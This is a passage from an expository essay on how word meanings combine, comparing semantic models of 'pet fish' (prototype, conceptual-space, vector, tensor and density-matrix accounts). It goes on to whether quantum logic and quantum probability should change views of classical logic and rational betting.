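In the experiment where people chose meals for Alice, for example, their choices depended strongly on context. But nobody would infer that "soup" and "salad" have no meaning outside the experiment, since people had to know what the words meant to follow the rule about calories.

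The inference fails for interpreting words as well as for choosing soup, though a contextualist might object that the two are different. To see this, suppose an invented language has three adjectives, "dax", "wug" and "blick", each of which can mean either "hot" or "cold". When two of them occur together, the grammar requires them to have opposite senses, but either may be the hot one. Readers therefore take "dax wug" to mean "hot and cold" half the time and "cold and hot" the other half, and they treat the other two pairs the same way.

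These interpretations follow the same pattern as the imaginary poll about X, Y and Z, so they are as contextual as they could be. But every word has a fixed dictionary entry, and these entries and the grammar determine which readings each phrase allows, so the language is compositional. It even passes Westerståhl's test, because the three adjectives are synonyms and swapping them never changes the set of permitted readings.

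The contextual data do rule out the view that each reader of this language privately attaches a single sense to each word and reports it regardless of the neighboring word. Few theories of meaning make such a strong claim. Kaplan holds that the word "I" has a definite rule but no definite referent until somebody speaks, and Travis holds that "green" has a definite meaning but no definite standard until there is an occasion for using it. Bruza and colleagues used "compositional" to mean fitting a joint distribution, a statistical property that a phrase can lack even if its meaning depends only on its parts and the grammar.

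The inference also fails in the opposite direction. Suppose readers invented a sense for every word by tossing a separate coin each time. No word would have a definite sense before anyone read it, but the answers would fit a joint distribution because they would be independent. A test for contextuality would not detect any, even though meanings are most indeterminate in this case.

Tests of learning would be more informative. If people who have seen a new word in a few phrases agree on what it means in new phrases, they must have learned something about the word that goes beyond the original ones.

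## How can semantic analysis represent meanings that shift in combination?

To explain how people understand new phrases, a theory of meaning needs a representation for each word and an operation that combines them. Linguists and computer scientists have developed several methods that allow a word's contribution to change with its neighbors. We can compare these methods by applying each to "pet fish" and asking three questions:

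- Does it produce the guppy effect for a guppy or a goldfish?
- Does one systematic procedure cover new phrases?
- Does the result support inferences, such as that a pet fish is a fish?

### Truth conditions with added content

In truth-conditional semantics, a noun's meaning in a given context is a function that returns "true" or "false" for each object. The function for "fish" returns "true" for a trout or a guppy and "false" for a cat. The simplest rule for combining "pet" and "fish" is Boolean conjunction, which guarantees that every pet fish is a fish but leaves out typicality.

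In *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality* (2015), Guillermo Del Pinal gives nouns two kinds of content. E-structure determines the noun's extension. C-structure, which resembles a prototype, describes how the things in the extension look, what they are made of, what they are for and how they come into being. C-structure does not determine the extension, since a gun that no longer shoots is still a gun.

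Del Pinal's main evidence comes from words like "fake". If something is a fake gun, we can infer that it is not a gun and that somebody made it to look like one. We could not draw the second inference from the set of guns alone, so "fake" must also use information about how guns look. Related adjectives use different parts of the noun's content. A counterfeit Rolex is meant to look and work like a Rolex, but an artificial heart is meant only to work like a heart. Because each adjective performs a fixed operation and the noun supplies the details, the same lexical entry for "fake" also covers "fake smile" and "fake lawyer".

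For "pet fish", Del Pinal, in *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, describes a process with three stages:

1. Context selects some of the information that people have stored with each word. Next to "fish", "pet" suggests decoration more than companionship. Next to "pet", "fish" suggests small ornamental fish.
2. A fixed rule adds the selected content of "pet" to the prototype of "fish" and leaves the rest of that prototype unchanged.
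3. People use their general knowledge to adjust the result, for example by adding bright colors and a tank.

With the first stage, the rule produces a small ornamental fish rather than something like a trout that keeps its owner company. A guppy matches a small ornamental fish better than it matches a trout, so the account produces the guppy effect, though it does not predict how large the effect is.

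The first stage can only select information that people already associate with a word. Recanati's theory allows much freer adjustments. Del Pinal objects in *Meaning, Modulation, and Context* that this theory predicts meanings sentences do not have. "Mary stopped the apple" cannot mean that she stopped eating it, although that would often be the most relevant interpretation. Similarly, if leaf A is painted green and leaf B is naturally the same shade, "Leaf A is green but leaf B isn't" cannot mean that only leaf A is painted green.

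Some evidence suggests that people combine words before they bring in general knowledge. Bruza and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which "boiled celery" brought "green" to mind before the emergent property "soft". Del Pinal points out that people who gave "arctic bicycle" the emergent feature of spiked tires had no strict time limit, so they could have worked it out after combining the words. He accepts that existing experiments do not settle the matter. Under the account, an unexpected feature can come from either selection or later reasoning, so only experiments that measure timing can test it properly.

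### Regions in a conceptual space

In *Conceptual Spaces*, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts geometrically. A quality dimension is a scale such as weight, pitch or brightness. Closely connected dimensions form a domain, as hue, saturation and brightness do for color. A property is a region in one domain. *Shape space as a conceptual space* (2025) gives the example of "blue", a region that runs from navy to sky blue. A concept is a set of such regions, weighted by importance.

 

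Gärdenfors requires these regions to be convex, so anything between two instances of a concept is also an instance. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) also defines a fuzzy version, in which each point has a grade from 0 to 1.

When a modifier combines with a noun, its region replaces the noun's region in the same domain. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) distinguishes "green apple", where "green" narrows the range of apple colors because some apples are green, from "purple banana", where "purple" replaces the banana's usual color. For "red wine", Gärdenfors shrinks the whole color space to the colors that wine can have, then locates "red" within that smaller space. In "pet fish", the modifier could move the habitat region from seas and rivers to homes without changing the regions for gills and scales. A goldfish would then be closer to the center of "pet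 fish" than to the center of "fish".

Lewis and Lawry (2016), in *Hierarchical conceptual spaces for concept combination*, give a numerical example. They weight living in a house at 0.6 and being furry at 0.4 for the concept "pet", and living in water and being scaly at 0.5 each for "fish". They suppose that a goldfish lives in a house and in water, is not furry, and is scaly to degree 0.25, so it scores 0.6 as a pet and 0.625 as a fish.

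Lewis and Lawry treat the boundary of "pet fish" as uncertain, so an item's grade is the probability that it falls inside that boundary. With the range of boundaries they chose, the grade equals 0.2 plus 0.8 times the average of the item's grades as a pet and as a fish. The goldfish gets 0.69, higher than either of those two grades, and a cat and a cod each get 0.6.

The guppy effect in this example depends on the extra 0.2 that every object receives, so even a tree gets 0.2 as a pet fish. Lewis and Lawry acknowledge this problem and suggest other distributions for the boundary. One would give the tree 0 but, with the other numbers unchanged, would give the cat 0.75 and the goldfish only 0.73. They also point out that an animal with both fur and scales would be the best pet fish, because their example ignores the conflict between the two. Gärdenfors's rule of replacement could avoid this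 if fur and scales belonged to one domain.

### Adding and multiplying word vectors

Researchers can also build representations from text, without choosing the relevant properties in advance. They count how often a word occurs near each word on a list, and use the counts as the coordinates of a vector. If "goldfish" and "guppy" both often occur near "tank" and "bowl", their vectors point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

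*A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon* (Coecke and Lewis, 2015) uses an example with invented weights for six attributes. The weights could instead come from text or from people's ratings.

| Attribute | Pet | Fish | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cared for | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Vicious | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fluffy | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaly | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives in the sea | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
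| Lives in a house | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

"Goldfish" has a similarity of 0.73 to "pet" and 0.60 to "fish". Its similarity is 0.81 to the sum of the "pet" and "fish" vectors, and 0.91 to their product, which multiplies them attribute by attribute. Both operations therefore produce the guppy effect. Multiplication does better here because it removes any attribute that either word lacks, so the vector for "pet fish" does not include being fluffy or living in the sea.

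Averaging two vectors can produce the guppy effect, which averaging two grades never can. The average of two vectors, which points in the same direction as their sum, can be closer in direction to a third vector than either original is. For example, "pet" differs from "goldfish" mainly in being fluffy and not very scaly, while "fish" differs mainly in being vicious and living in the sea. Combining "pet" and "fish" dilutes both sets of differences, so the result can be closer to "goldfish" than either word is alone.

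However, addition and multiplication give the same result in any order, so "pet fish" gets the same vector as "fish pet", and "James shoots pigeons" gets the same vector as "pigeons shoot James".

### Letting grammar choose the operation

In 2010, Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark proposed a model in which grammar determines how words combine. A noun is still a vector, but an adjective is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. A transitive verb is a three-dimensional array, or tensor, that takes the vectors for a subject and an object and produces a vector for the sentence.

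Each word also has a grammatical type. A noun has type n, and an adjective has type n nˡ, which means that it produces a noun when followed by one. In "pet fish", the nˡ of "pet" cancels the n of "fish" and leaves n, the type of the whole phrase. This cancellation corresponds to multiplying the matrix for "pet" by the vector for "fish". The result has the same six attributes as any other noun, so we can compare it with "goldfish". If we instead combined two nouns by a tensor product, as some quantum models do, the phrase would have 36 numbers, and we could not compare it directly with its parts.

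For a small example, suppose that "pet" moves all the weight for living in the sea to living in a house. For these two attributes, its matrix is:

| | Old weight for sea | Old weight for house |
|---|---|---|
| New weight for sea | 0 | 0 |
| New weight for house | 1 | 1 |

"Fish" has weights of 0.8 for the sea and 0.3 for a house. In "pet fish", the weight for the sea becomes 0 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.3 = 0, and the weight for a house becomes 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.1. If the other four attributes stay the same, the similarity of "goldfish" to "pet fish" is 0.83, which is higher than its similarity to "pet" or "fish".

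The same matrix does not change "cat", which has no weight for the sea. "Pet" therefore has one fixed meaning but changes different nouns in different ways. This makes the model both compositional and sensitive to the neighboring word.

We chose this matrix by hand to get the desired result. Coecke and Lewis instead build the adjective "pet" by adding the vectors for "dog", "cat" and "goldfish", example nouns that occur with it. They then multiply the sum by "fish", attribute by attribute, which is equivalent to using a matrix with the sum along its diagonal. The result has a similarity of 0.94 to "goldfish", compared with 0.59 to "shark" and 0.55 to "cat".

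This success depends on including the goldfish among the pets. If we add only "dog" and "cat", "pet" has no weight for scales, so multiplication removes the scales from "pet fish". The similarity of "goldfish" then falls to 0.60, and the guppy effect disappears. The example may describe someone who remembers pet fish, but it does not explain how someone who knew only furry pets would understand the phrase.

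The model is sensitive to word order. If we build an adjective "fish" from "goldfish" and "shark" in the same way and apply it to the noun "pet", "shark" has a similarity of 0.30 to "fish pet", about half its similarity to "pet fish".

Coecke and Lewis also model the phrases Hampton used, with a matrix for "is" that records how well attributes go together. In their example, "cat" has a similarity of 0.78 to "pet which is a fish" and 0.65 to "fish which is a pet". "Pet" therefore has more influence when it comes first, which is the opposite of the order effect in Hampton's experiments.

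They then fitted the matrix for "is" to Hampton's ratings of how important various properties were to six pairs of concepts and to their conjunctions. The fit was almost perfect, but they acknowledge that it has no statistical significance. For a pair with 20 properties, the matrix would have 400 adjustable numbers to match 40 ratings. With enough dimensions, a matrix can reproduce any vector for an adjective-noun combination, much as Zadrozny's tables can reproduce any assignment of meanings. A better test would be to build the matrix for "pet" from some phrases and use it to predict others.

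### Density matrices for ambiguous words

"Fish" can mean an animal or a food, and a single vector blends the two senses. A density matrix can keep them separate and record how likely each one is. Coecke and Lewis point to a 2015 proposal by Piedeleu and colleagues that uses density matrices for ambiguous words within the tensor model.

Suppose that, without any context, the two senses are equally likely:

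| | Animal | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Food | 0 | 0.5 |

The numbers on the diagonal are the probabilities of the senses. The zeros elsewhere mean this is an ordinary mixture, in which the word has one sense or the other. In an equal superposition, the kind of state Kitto and Bruza use for "bat", the other two entries would have a size of 0.5 as well.

Suppose "pet" fits the animal sense nine times as well as the food sense, giving weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying these by the probabilities for "fish", which are 0.5 each, gives 0.45 and 0.05. We divide both by their total to get new probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. A word like "fried" would shift the probabilities toward food instead.

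This calculation is the same as Bayes's rule in classical probability, because every off-diagonal entry is zero. Reducing ambiguity therefore does not by itself require quantum probability. If the entries represent kinds of animal instead, multiplying and rescaling can also produce the guppy effect, as they did with Zadeh's fuzzy grades.

*Phase-Associative Memory* (Vishwakarma and Agostino, 2026) tested a related use of quantum mathematics on ordinary text, though not density matrices or ambiguous words specifically. It compared language models that represent words with complex numbers to similar models that use only real numbers, at sizes from 5 million to 100 million parameters. The complex-number models predicted text less accurately at every size, but they improved faster as they grew. According to the fitted trends, multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces prediction error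 by 29% in the complex-number models and 24% in the real-number models.

Vishwakarma and Agostino suggest that complex models might eventually match the best current models with a tenth of the parameters. By their estimate of current model sizes, such a model would be about a thousand times larger than any they trained. At the sizes they tested, the quantum-inspired representation was a disadvantage.

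### Similarity and inference

The methods differ most in the inferences they support.

| Method | Guppy effect | Systematic composition | "A pet fish is a fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth conditions alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Del Pinal's entries | Yes, but without numbers | Yes, after context selects features | Yes |
| Conceptual spaces | Depends on the weights and rule | Yes for simple modifiers | Only if the new region stays inside "fish" |
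| Added or multiplied vectors | Yes in the example | Yes, but ignores word order | Not from similarity |
| Tensor models | Depends on the matrix | Yes, guided by grammar | Not from similarity |
| Density matrices | Possible with rescaling | Yes within a tensor model | Possible with a measure of inclusion |

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to inference because it is the same in both directions. "Goldfish" is as similar to "fish" as "fish" is to "goldfish", although all goldfish are fish and not all fish are goldfish. Similarity also doesn't determine category membership. In Coecke and Lewis's example, "shark" has a similarity of 0.97 to "fish" and "goldfish" only 0.60, although both animals are fully fish.

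Coecke and Lewis mention relative entropy, a measure that depends on direction, as a way to represent such relations. Suppose "fish" is half goldfish and half cod, while "goldfish" is all goldfish. The relative entropy of "goldfish" with respect to "fish" is 1 bit, because "fish" gives goldfish a probability of one half. In the other direction it is infinite, because "goldfish" gives cod a probability of 0. The finite value shows that "fish" covers everything in "goldfish", and the infinite value shows that "goldfish" does not cover everything in "fish".

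In a conceptual space, one concept implies another if its region lies inside the other's. "Green apple" implies "apple" because "green" only narrows the region for "apple". But a purple banana falls outside the usual region for "banana", so the geometry alone doesn't support the inference that it is a banana. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021), whose own account of concepts relies centrally on ordering properties, notes that Gärdenfors does not consider how to order them in his spaces. *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (2017) finds no systematic method for using grammatical structure in these spaces, and proposes one based on the same mathematics as the tensor models.

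Del Pinal's separation of extension from typical features avoids the problem with purple bananas. It also allows some inferences to be certain and others only likely. A pet fish is certainly a fish, but it may lack some typical features of fish. In a 2007 experiment that Del Pinal discusses, people rated from 1 to 10 how likely statements were to be true. The average rating was 8.3 for statements like "Ducks have webbed feet", 7.0 when the statements were about baby ducks, and 6.5 when they were about Peruvian baby ducks.

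Fodor and his colleagues took this as evidence against theories in which a phrase inherits the noun's typical features. Del Pinal replies that people may inherit the feature and then trust it less because the phrase describes an unusual group. This is plausible, but it again relies on reasoning that happens after the words have combined.

Even whether a phrase implies its noun can depend on the noun. Potts, in *Adjectives and semantic composition*, counts an adjective as privative only if it excludes the noun's members for every noun. "Artificial" doesn't meet this definition, because an artificial reef is a reef, even though an artificial flower is not a flower. The dissertation *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs* finds that privative meanings are not limited to one class of adjectives. This favors methods that, like Del Pinal's, let the noun's content affect the inference.

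The methods also handle different kinds of context. A tensor model can let "pet" affect "fish", but if its word representations stay fixed, "green leaves" has the same vector whether Pia is talking to a stage designer or a botanist. Truth-conditional theories can make the function for "green" depend on the conversation as well. In both cases, a fixed rule combines the words, so a phrase can have a systematic meaning even though what its words contribute varies with context.

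## Should the failure of classical models change our view of logic?

Many people who deny that chess is a sport still accept it as a sport which is a game. Answers like this show that people do not always follow the classical rule for "and". They do not alone show that classical logic is wrong or needs replacing, just as common mistakes in subtraction do not show that the rules of subtraction are wrong.

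### What follows and what to believe

*Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984) separates logic from reasoning. Logic concerns what follows from what, while reasoning is revising one's beliefs. From "p" and "if p then q", it follows that q, but someone who believes both premises need not come to believe q. If q is absurd, it may be better to give up one of the premises. If q is trivial, there may be no point in remembering it.

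Harman adds that even a rule against inconsistent beliefs has exceptions. People who find a contradiction in their beliefs may have no time to work out how best to fix it, and can reasonably live with it for a while. In classical logic, "chess is a sport which is a game" and "chess is not a sport" cannot both be true if "sport" means the same in each, but logic does not determine which to give up.

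The distinction also shows that some departures from the Boolean rule are reasonable. Suppose someone is 70% sure that an item is a sport and, independently, 70% sure that it is a game. They are then only 49% sure that it is both, so they might sensibly answer "yes" to each part and "no" to the conjunction. This could excuse some underextension, but not overextension, because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts.

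Harman suspects that logic has some special role in reasoning, but he finds no serious objection to treating it as a body of truths, like physics. Williamson, in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, compares folk logic and scientific logic to folk physics and scientific physics. On this view, experiments on overextension reveal people's folk logic, much as asking them how they expect a ball to fall reveals their folk physics. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* quotes Frege's view that the laws of logic prescribe how one should think, and people can break a prescription without refuting it.

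### Quantum logic and the distributive law

A more direct challenge to classical logic came from physics. In classical mechanics, a statement about a system corresponds to a set of possible states, and "and", "or" and "not" work as they do for any sets. Birkhoff and von Neumann (1936), in *The Logic of Quantum Mechanics*, proposed that in quantum mechanics a statement corresponds to a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. The logical words then have these meanings:

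- "A and B" is the intersection of the two subspaces.
- "A or B" is their span, the smallest subspace that contains both.
- "Not A" contains everything at right angles to A.
- A implies B when A lies inside B.

"Or" has to be the span because the union of two different lines is not a subspace. The span of two lines is the whole plane that contains them, including directions that lie on neither line.

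This breaks the distributive law, by which "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". Let A, B and C be three different lines through the origin of a plane:

1. "B or C" is the whole plane, so "A and (B or C)" is the line A.
2. "A and B" is only the origin, which represents an impossible statement, and so is "A and C".
3. "(A and B) or (A and C)" is therefore also impossible, although "A and (B or C)" is not.

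The two-dimensional model of Linda contains three such lines, for "feminist", "bank teller" and "not a bank teller". In quantum logic, "feminist, and either a bank teller or not" is equivalent to "feminist". But "feminist and bank teller" and "feminist and not a bank teller" are both impossible.

The distributive law still holds for compatible statements, which observers can check together. In general, quantum logic keeps only a weaker law, called orthomodularity: if A implies B, then B is equivalent to "A, or else B and not A". Birkhoff and von Neumann took mechanics as evidence that the distributive law is the weakest link in the algebra of logic.

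### Is logic empirical?

In 1968, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that quantum mechanics gives us reason to change our logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory*, he held that logic is "as empirical as geometry." People once considered Euclid's geometry certain without any need for observation, but physicists abandoned it as a description of space when they accepted relativity. Putnam thought we should abandon the distributive law in the same way.

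Putnam's argument is easiest to follow in the double-slit experiment. Suppose an electron reaches a certain spot, having gone through slit 1 or slit 2. By the distributive law, it either reached the spot and went through slit 1, or reached the spot and went through slit 2. Adding the probabilities measured with one slit open at a time then gives the wrong prediction. Without the distributive law, we can't split the event into these two cases, so the argument gives no reason to add the probabilities. *Quantum logic* (Forrest, 1998) explains that by rejecting the law, Putnam hoped to keep the idea that each electron goes through one slit or the other.

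Few philosophers now accept this solution, and Putnam himself eventually retracted it. He wanted physical quantities to have definite values before anyone measures them, but a theorem by the mathematician Andrew Gleason rules out assigning such values to all quantities at once in the way Putnam seems to have intended. The encyclopedia also describes a less dramatic reading, in which the subspaces represent possible results of measurements. On this reading, it is no surprise that results nobody can obtain together do not combine like ordinary statements, and nothing follows about logic itself.

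Saul Kripke argues in *The Question of Logic* (2024), which grew out of a 1974 lecture, that people cannot adopt a logic as they would a scientific hypothesis, because they need logical principles to formulate and evaluate any formal system.

Suppose someone never applies general statements to particular cases. When told that all guppies are fish, they do not conclude that this guppy is a fish. We might teach them the rule that every general statement implies its instances. But the rule is itself a general statement, so they cannot apply it to the statement about guppies. Someone who does not already reason in accordance with the rule therefore cannot start doing so just by accepting it. Philosophers call this the adoption problem.

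The problem is less obviously relevant to Putnam, who wanted people to stop relying on one inference rather than adopt a new one. Boghossian and Wright (2024) argue in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* that Kripke's version depends on assumptions that are natural but can be resisted. They still think a similar problem affects some basic principles.

Williamson gives an apparent example of people successfully adopting an alternative logic. Intuitionists reject the law that every statement is either true or has a true negation. Some of Williamson's contemporaries at Oxford seemed to adopt intuitionistic logic, and intuitionists also use it when they reason about logic. But he agrees with Kripke that many proponents of alternative logics rely on classical logic to work out what follows in their own systems, and do little to justify this.

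### A logic people may already use

*Quantum Logics in Cognition* (Fernández Cuesta, Piazzai and Rivieccio, 2025) suggests a way around the adoption problem. It distinguishes *logica docens*, the formal systems that logicians study and teach, from *logica utens*, the rules people treat as canonical and apply by default. Kripke assumed that only classical logic belongs to *logica utens*. If people already reason by quantum logic without knowing it, they don't need to adopt it.

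They keep classical logic and use it, together with set theory, to define quantum logic. They suggest that people may use more than one logic, with classical logic as the framework in which the others are defined. Quantum logic could still describe how people think, just as a psychologist can use correct arithmetic to describe a child's faulty arithmetic. But because its definition depends on classical logic, it gives little support to the claim that classical logic is wrong.

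Their evidence comes from psychological research on quantum models, and they concede that it supports quantum probability in people's judgments, not quantum logic. They hope the two go together because both use subspaces, but some of their examples do not clearly require either. In one study, white Americans expressed more positive views of African Americans to a black interviewer than to a white one. The interviewer directly influenced the answers, and classical probability can describe that influence.

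*What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making* (Pothos, Waddup and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Townsend and colleagues that better matches a failure of the distributive law. Participants saw a face and decided whether to attack or withdraw. When they first had to classify the face as good or bad, they called it bad and attacked 52% of the time, and called it good and attacked 7% of the time, so they attacked 59% of the time in total. When they did not have to classify it, they attacked 69% of the time.

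If "attack" were equivalent to "attack and good, or attack and bad", the totals should have been the same. Quantum logic allows the undivided event to be more probable than its two parts together. But classifying a face may itself change what a person does next. If so, the two totals come from different conditions, as with Szabó's point about one open slit and two, and do not conflict with classical probability.

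### Testing quantum logic on combined concepts

The proposal has more trouble with combined concepts. In quantum logic, "A and B" still implies A, because the intersection of two subspaces lies inside each of them. Birkhoff and von Neumann also point out that a statement is never more probable than one it implies. "A and B" therefore cannot be more probable than A, as in classical probability. If people used the "and" of quantum logic with fixed meanings, they would not overextend conjunctions or judge "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller".

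Quantum logic does relax some classical limits. In the Linda model, "feminist" has a probability of 0.80 and "not a bank teller" has a probability of 0.90, so in classical probability, the probability of both must be at least 0.70. In quantum logic it is 0, because the model represents the two descriptions as different lines, which meet only at the origin. We can compare each limit with the judgments people made.

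| Classical limit | In quantum logic | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" is no more probable than A or B | Still holds | People often exceeded it |
| "A and B" is at least A + B − 1 | Can fail | No conjunction fell below it in the Brussels negation experiment |
| "A or B" is no less probable than A or B | Still holds | Refrigerators and some other items fell below it |
| "A or B" is at most A + B | Can fail | 11 of 24 items exceeded it for "fruits or vegetables" |
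| The four conjunctions of A, B and their negations add up to 1 | They add up to at most 1 | They added up to 1.81 on average |

For conjunctions, quantum logic keeps the limit that people broke and relaxes the one they respected. The last row is a bigger problem for quantum logic than it looks. Because the four conjunctions are at right angles to one another, their total can fall below 1 but never rise above it.

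Quantum logic can fit the mushroom's ratings, which Aerts's two-sector formula cannot. If the lines for "fruit" and "vegetable" have probabilities of 0 and 0.5, they can span a plane with a probability of 0.9, the mushroom's weight for "fruits or vegetables". Even so, Hampton's explanation that people took the phrase to mean fresh produce is simpler.

The cognitive models produce overextension by using something other than the "and" of quantum logic. In Aerts's model, the arrow for "food and plant" is the sum of the arrows for "food" and "plant", so it lies in their span, which represents "or" in quantum logic. The model of Linda instead uses the sequence "feminist, then bank teller".

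That sequence has a probability of 0.40 in the example, while the quantum-logical "feminist and bank teller" has 0. No other subspace can represent the sequence either. Any possible statement in quantum logic has a probability of 1 in the states inside its subspace, but the sequence never has a probability above 0.50, since "bank teller" has a probability of 0.50 after a "yes" to "feminist". People could therefore follow this model perfectly without using quantum logic's rule for "and".

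There is also more than one quantum logic to test. Fernández Cuesta and colleagues describe five candidates for "if A then B", each giving a different logic. They hope quantum logic will yield more predictions like the QQ equality, which has no adjustable parameters. The limits it places on "and" are predictions of this kind, but the data on overextension contradict them.

### Sure losses

Even if classical logic survives, it could be rational to make judgments that break classical probability. The usual argument against this is the Dutch book argument. *"It from bit" and the quantum probability rule* (2013) defines a person's degree of belief in an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of bets at such prices that loses the person money whatever happens. People can avoid one if and only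 if their degrees of belief obey the usual axioms of probability.

Suppose someone values a ticket on "Linda is a feminist bank teller" at 40 cents and one on "Linda is a bank teller" at 10 cents, as in the quantum example. A bookmaker sells them the 40-cent ticket and buys the 10-cent ticket from them, so they start 30 cents down.

| What Linda turns out to be | Received on the ticket bought | Paid on the ticket sold | Overall result |
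|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist bank teller | $1 | $1 | −$0.30 |
| Bank teller but not a feminist | $0 | $1 | −$1.30 |
| Not a bank teller | $0 | $0 | −$0.30 |

This matters even if the person never meets a bookmaker, because, as *Conditions for compatibility of quantum state assignments* explains, the bookmaker only exposes an inconsistency in the person's betting behavior. Pothos, Waddup and colleagues note that the argument applies when stakes are small and similar, but can fail when people are especially averse to risk or loss.

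The betting argument is also harder to apply to membership judgments. Someone who paid $1.81 for tickets on the four combinations of "fruit", "vegetable" and their negations would get back only $1 if exactly one ticket paid. But people can know everything about an olive and still disagree about whether it is a fruit, so nobody could settle the bets without first choosing a definition. A membership weight of 0.53 may also mean that 53% of people are certain, not that anyone considers 53 cents a fair price.

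### When two bets are really the same

In *The rational status of quantum cognition* (2017), Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues reply that "bank teller" alone and "bank teller" in the context of "feminist" may be different events, like the separate events in the classical model of mint. If so, a bookmaker could not guarantee a profit by trading one ticket against the other.

They support this with an example from physics. If an electron's spin is certain to be "up" when measured vertically, the probability of "down" is 0. But if someone measures the spin horizontally first, the electron's state changes, and the probability of getting "right" and then "down" is 1/4. A ticket on "right, then down" is therefore worth more than one on "down" measured immediately, and a person who prices them this way is not irrational.

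The comparison works less well for Linda, because asking whether she is a feminist does not change her job. If both tickets depend on Linda's job, "bank teller" is the same event on each, and the person in the example loses at least 30 cents. The reply succeeds only if people understand "bank teller" differently on the two tickets. Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that "bank teller" alone may bring to mind the characteristics of a typical bank teller, while in the combination it may mean only those unrelated to feminism. The person is then consistent but has misunderstood a bet about Linda's job.

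The reply is more convincing for combined concepts, where there may be no independent fact like Linda's job. If "vehicle" has a broader meaning in "vehicles which are not machines", as Hampton suspected, tickets on the two meanings need not cost the same. This defense requires only a change of meaning, which classical logic already allows.

Quantum probability can also be the right guide to betting when the system is quantum. *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* (2020) shows that an agent who holds certain minimal beliefs about a quantum system must use the quantum rule for probabilities to avoid a sure loss. Those beliefs are reasonable about an electron, but a person betting on Linda's job has no reason to hold them about her.
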